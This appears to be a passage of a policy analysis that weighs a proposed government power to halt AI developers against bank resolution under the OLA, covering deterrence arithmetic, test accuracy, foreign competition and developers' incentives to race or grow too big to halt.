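The OLA is meant to work largely through lenders, who gain nothing if a bank's gamble pays off. AI developers raise much of their money by selling shares. Shareholders do gain when a gamble pays off, so they may support one that a lender would refuse. In the first example, with an even chance that the power is used, recklessness gains the owners 10 and loses them 7.5, leaving them 2.5 better off on average.

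Shareholders still have reason to care about a halt, because they bear the company's losses. They also have less reason than a big bank's creditors to expect the government to cover those losses. Some developers have large obligations that resemble debt, such as Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power. Its suppliers, like lenders, need it to stay in business but don't share in the gains if it succeeds, so they could demand better terms if a halt seemed likely.

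The penalties also come at different times. By the time officials use the OLA, the bank is failing and its shares are worth little, so resolution takes away less than it appears to. A halt can come while a developer's business is booming, which should make it the stronger deterrent, provided that officials are willing to use it.

The trigger for a halt power is harder to define than the trigger for bank resolution. Accountants and investors can disagree about whether a bank is insolvent, but they are all comparing its assets with its debts. No similar measure exists for a model's danger. Gan assumes that regulators can observe the hazard and acknowledges that this is an idealization.

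The quality of the test affects the deterrence condition directly. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of producing a dangerous model and a reckless one has a 50% chance. If a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, recklessness raises the chance of a flag from 12.5% to 42.5%. That is the 30-point increase in the first example. With a worse test, which flags 60% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, the chance rises only from 33% to 45%. The expected loss from a certain halt falls from 15 to 6, which is too little to deter anyone. In general:

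**added chance of triggering = added chance of danger × (share of dangerous models flagged − share of safe models flagged)**

False alarms therefore weaken deterrence as much as missed dangers do. A government that responded to an unreliable test by halting more models on weaker evidence could easily weaken deterrence further.

Foreign competition also affects AI halts differently from bank resolution. European countries have their own resolution laws, so many of an American bank's foreign rivals face a similar threat, but a Chinese AI developer is outside the reach of an American halt power. The possibility that a foreign rival could overtake an American developer during a halt has two opposing effects in the deterrence condition. It would increase the developer's loss from a halt, but it would also make officials less willing to order one.

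Foreign rivals also limit how much a halt could achieve. In Gan's racing model, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, but only to 47% if it can delay development by at most 12 months.

### The case for deterrence

A halt power is most likely to deter a developer that would give up little by being careful. Suppose recklessness, such as releasing a model two weeks before officials have finished testing it, would gain the developer only 1. If its expected loss would be 15 were the power certain to be used, a 7% chance of use is enough to make it wait. This fits OpenAI's decision to limit its release of GPT-5.6 after the June order.

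Supporters can also argue that a halt power can deter developers even if officials aren't very willing to use it, provided each halt is costly enough, as a long one would be for a company with Anthropic's spending commitments.

The same threat may be too weak for the decisions that matter most. A developer gains far more by using a powerful internal model to speed up its research than by releasing a product early, and officials are much less likely to notice. It might also do enough safety work to stay below the trigger and then race harder. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs increase their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%, but by much less than if the labs had not sped up. A halt power could limit this if it also covered how fast a company scales, which officials can partly observe through its use of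 computing power.

### The case for a race

Developers may rush to grow because size could protect them from a halt, much as it protected some banks that became too big to fail. Suppose a developer expects an 80% chance that the halt power will be used against it, so its expected loss of 12 outweighs the gain of 10 from recklessness. Before the law takes effect, it signs up hospitals, banks and government agencies that would struggle without its model. If this reduces the chance of a halt to 60%, the expected loss falls to 9 and recklessness is worthwhile again, even without an exemption for existing models.

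A long debate in Congress would give developers time to do this, and no later order could control the methods they discovered in that time.

The best reply is that developers already have strong reasons to grow as fast as they can. A company using all the computing power it can get has little room to speed up, so a pending law might change its plans less than it changed those of the Landesbanken, which could borrow almost at will. There is also no sign that developers hurried to beat the EU's 2025 deadline, though they had much less to fear from it.

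The reply is weaker when applied to safety tests. A developer that can't get more computers can still finish sooner by testing less, and outsiders would find reduced testing harder to see than a rise in borrowing. Lawmakers could remove part of the incentive by making orders apply to both old and new models. They could also require important customers to have a substitute ready.

### The case for little effect

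Officials may hesitate to halt a leading developer for the same reason they hesitate to close a giant bank, and they may also worry about a foreign rival. Abiri's (2025) legal critique, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how American officials and companies argue that safety rules help China. In March 2025, for instance, OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". If developers expect this argument to win in an emergency, they can largely ignore the halt power. That would match the evidence from banks, which shows no sign that the OLA restrained the biggest ones.

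Abiri replies that a lead in AI is too short-lived to justify sacrificing safety. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, according to figures now more than a year old. He also argues that clear rules can help companies innovate by reducing uncertainty.

If he is right that leads are short-lived, a halt would set the country back less, and officials should be more willing to order one. But a foreign developer would also soon build the same dangerous model, so a halt would do less for safety. It would be most useful if developers could fix the danger within a few months and then share the fix.

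How officials see this trade-off may depend on the length of the halt. Gan reports an AI Futures Project estimate that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading American developers stopped. Under the FRONTIER Act, a temporary order followed by one final order could last 135 days. On that estimate, the United States would keep its lead through two such halts but lose it during a third. Officials who expected several emergencies might therefore save the power for the worst one, and developers would have less reason to fear a halt in the others.
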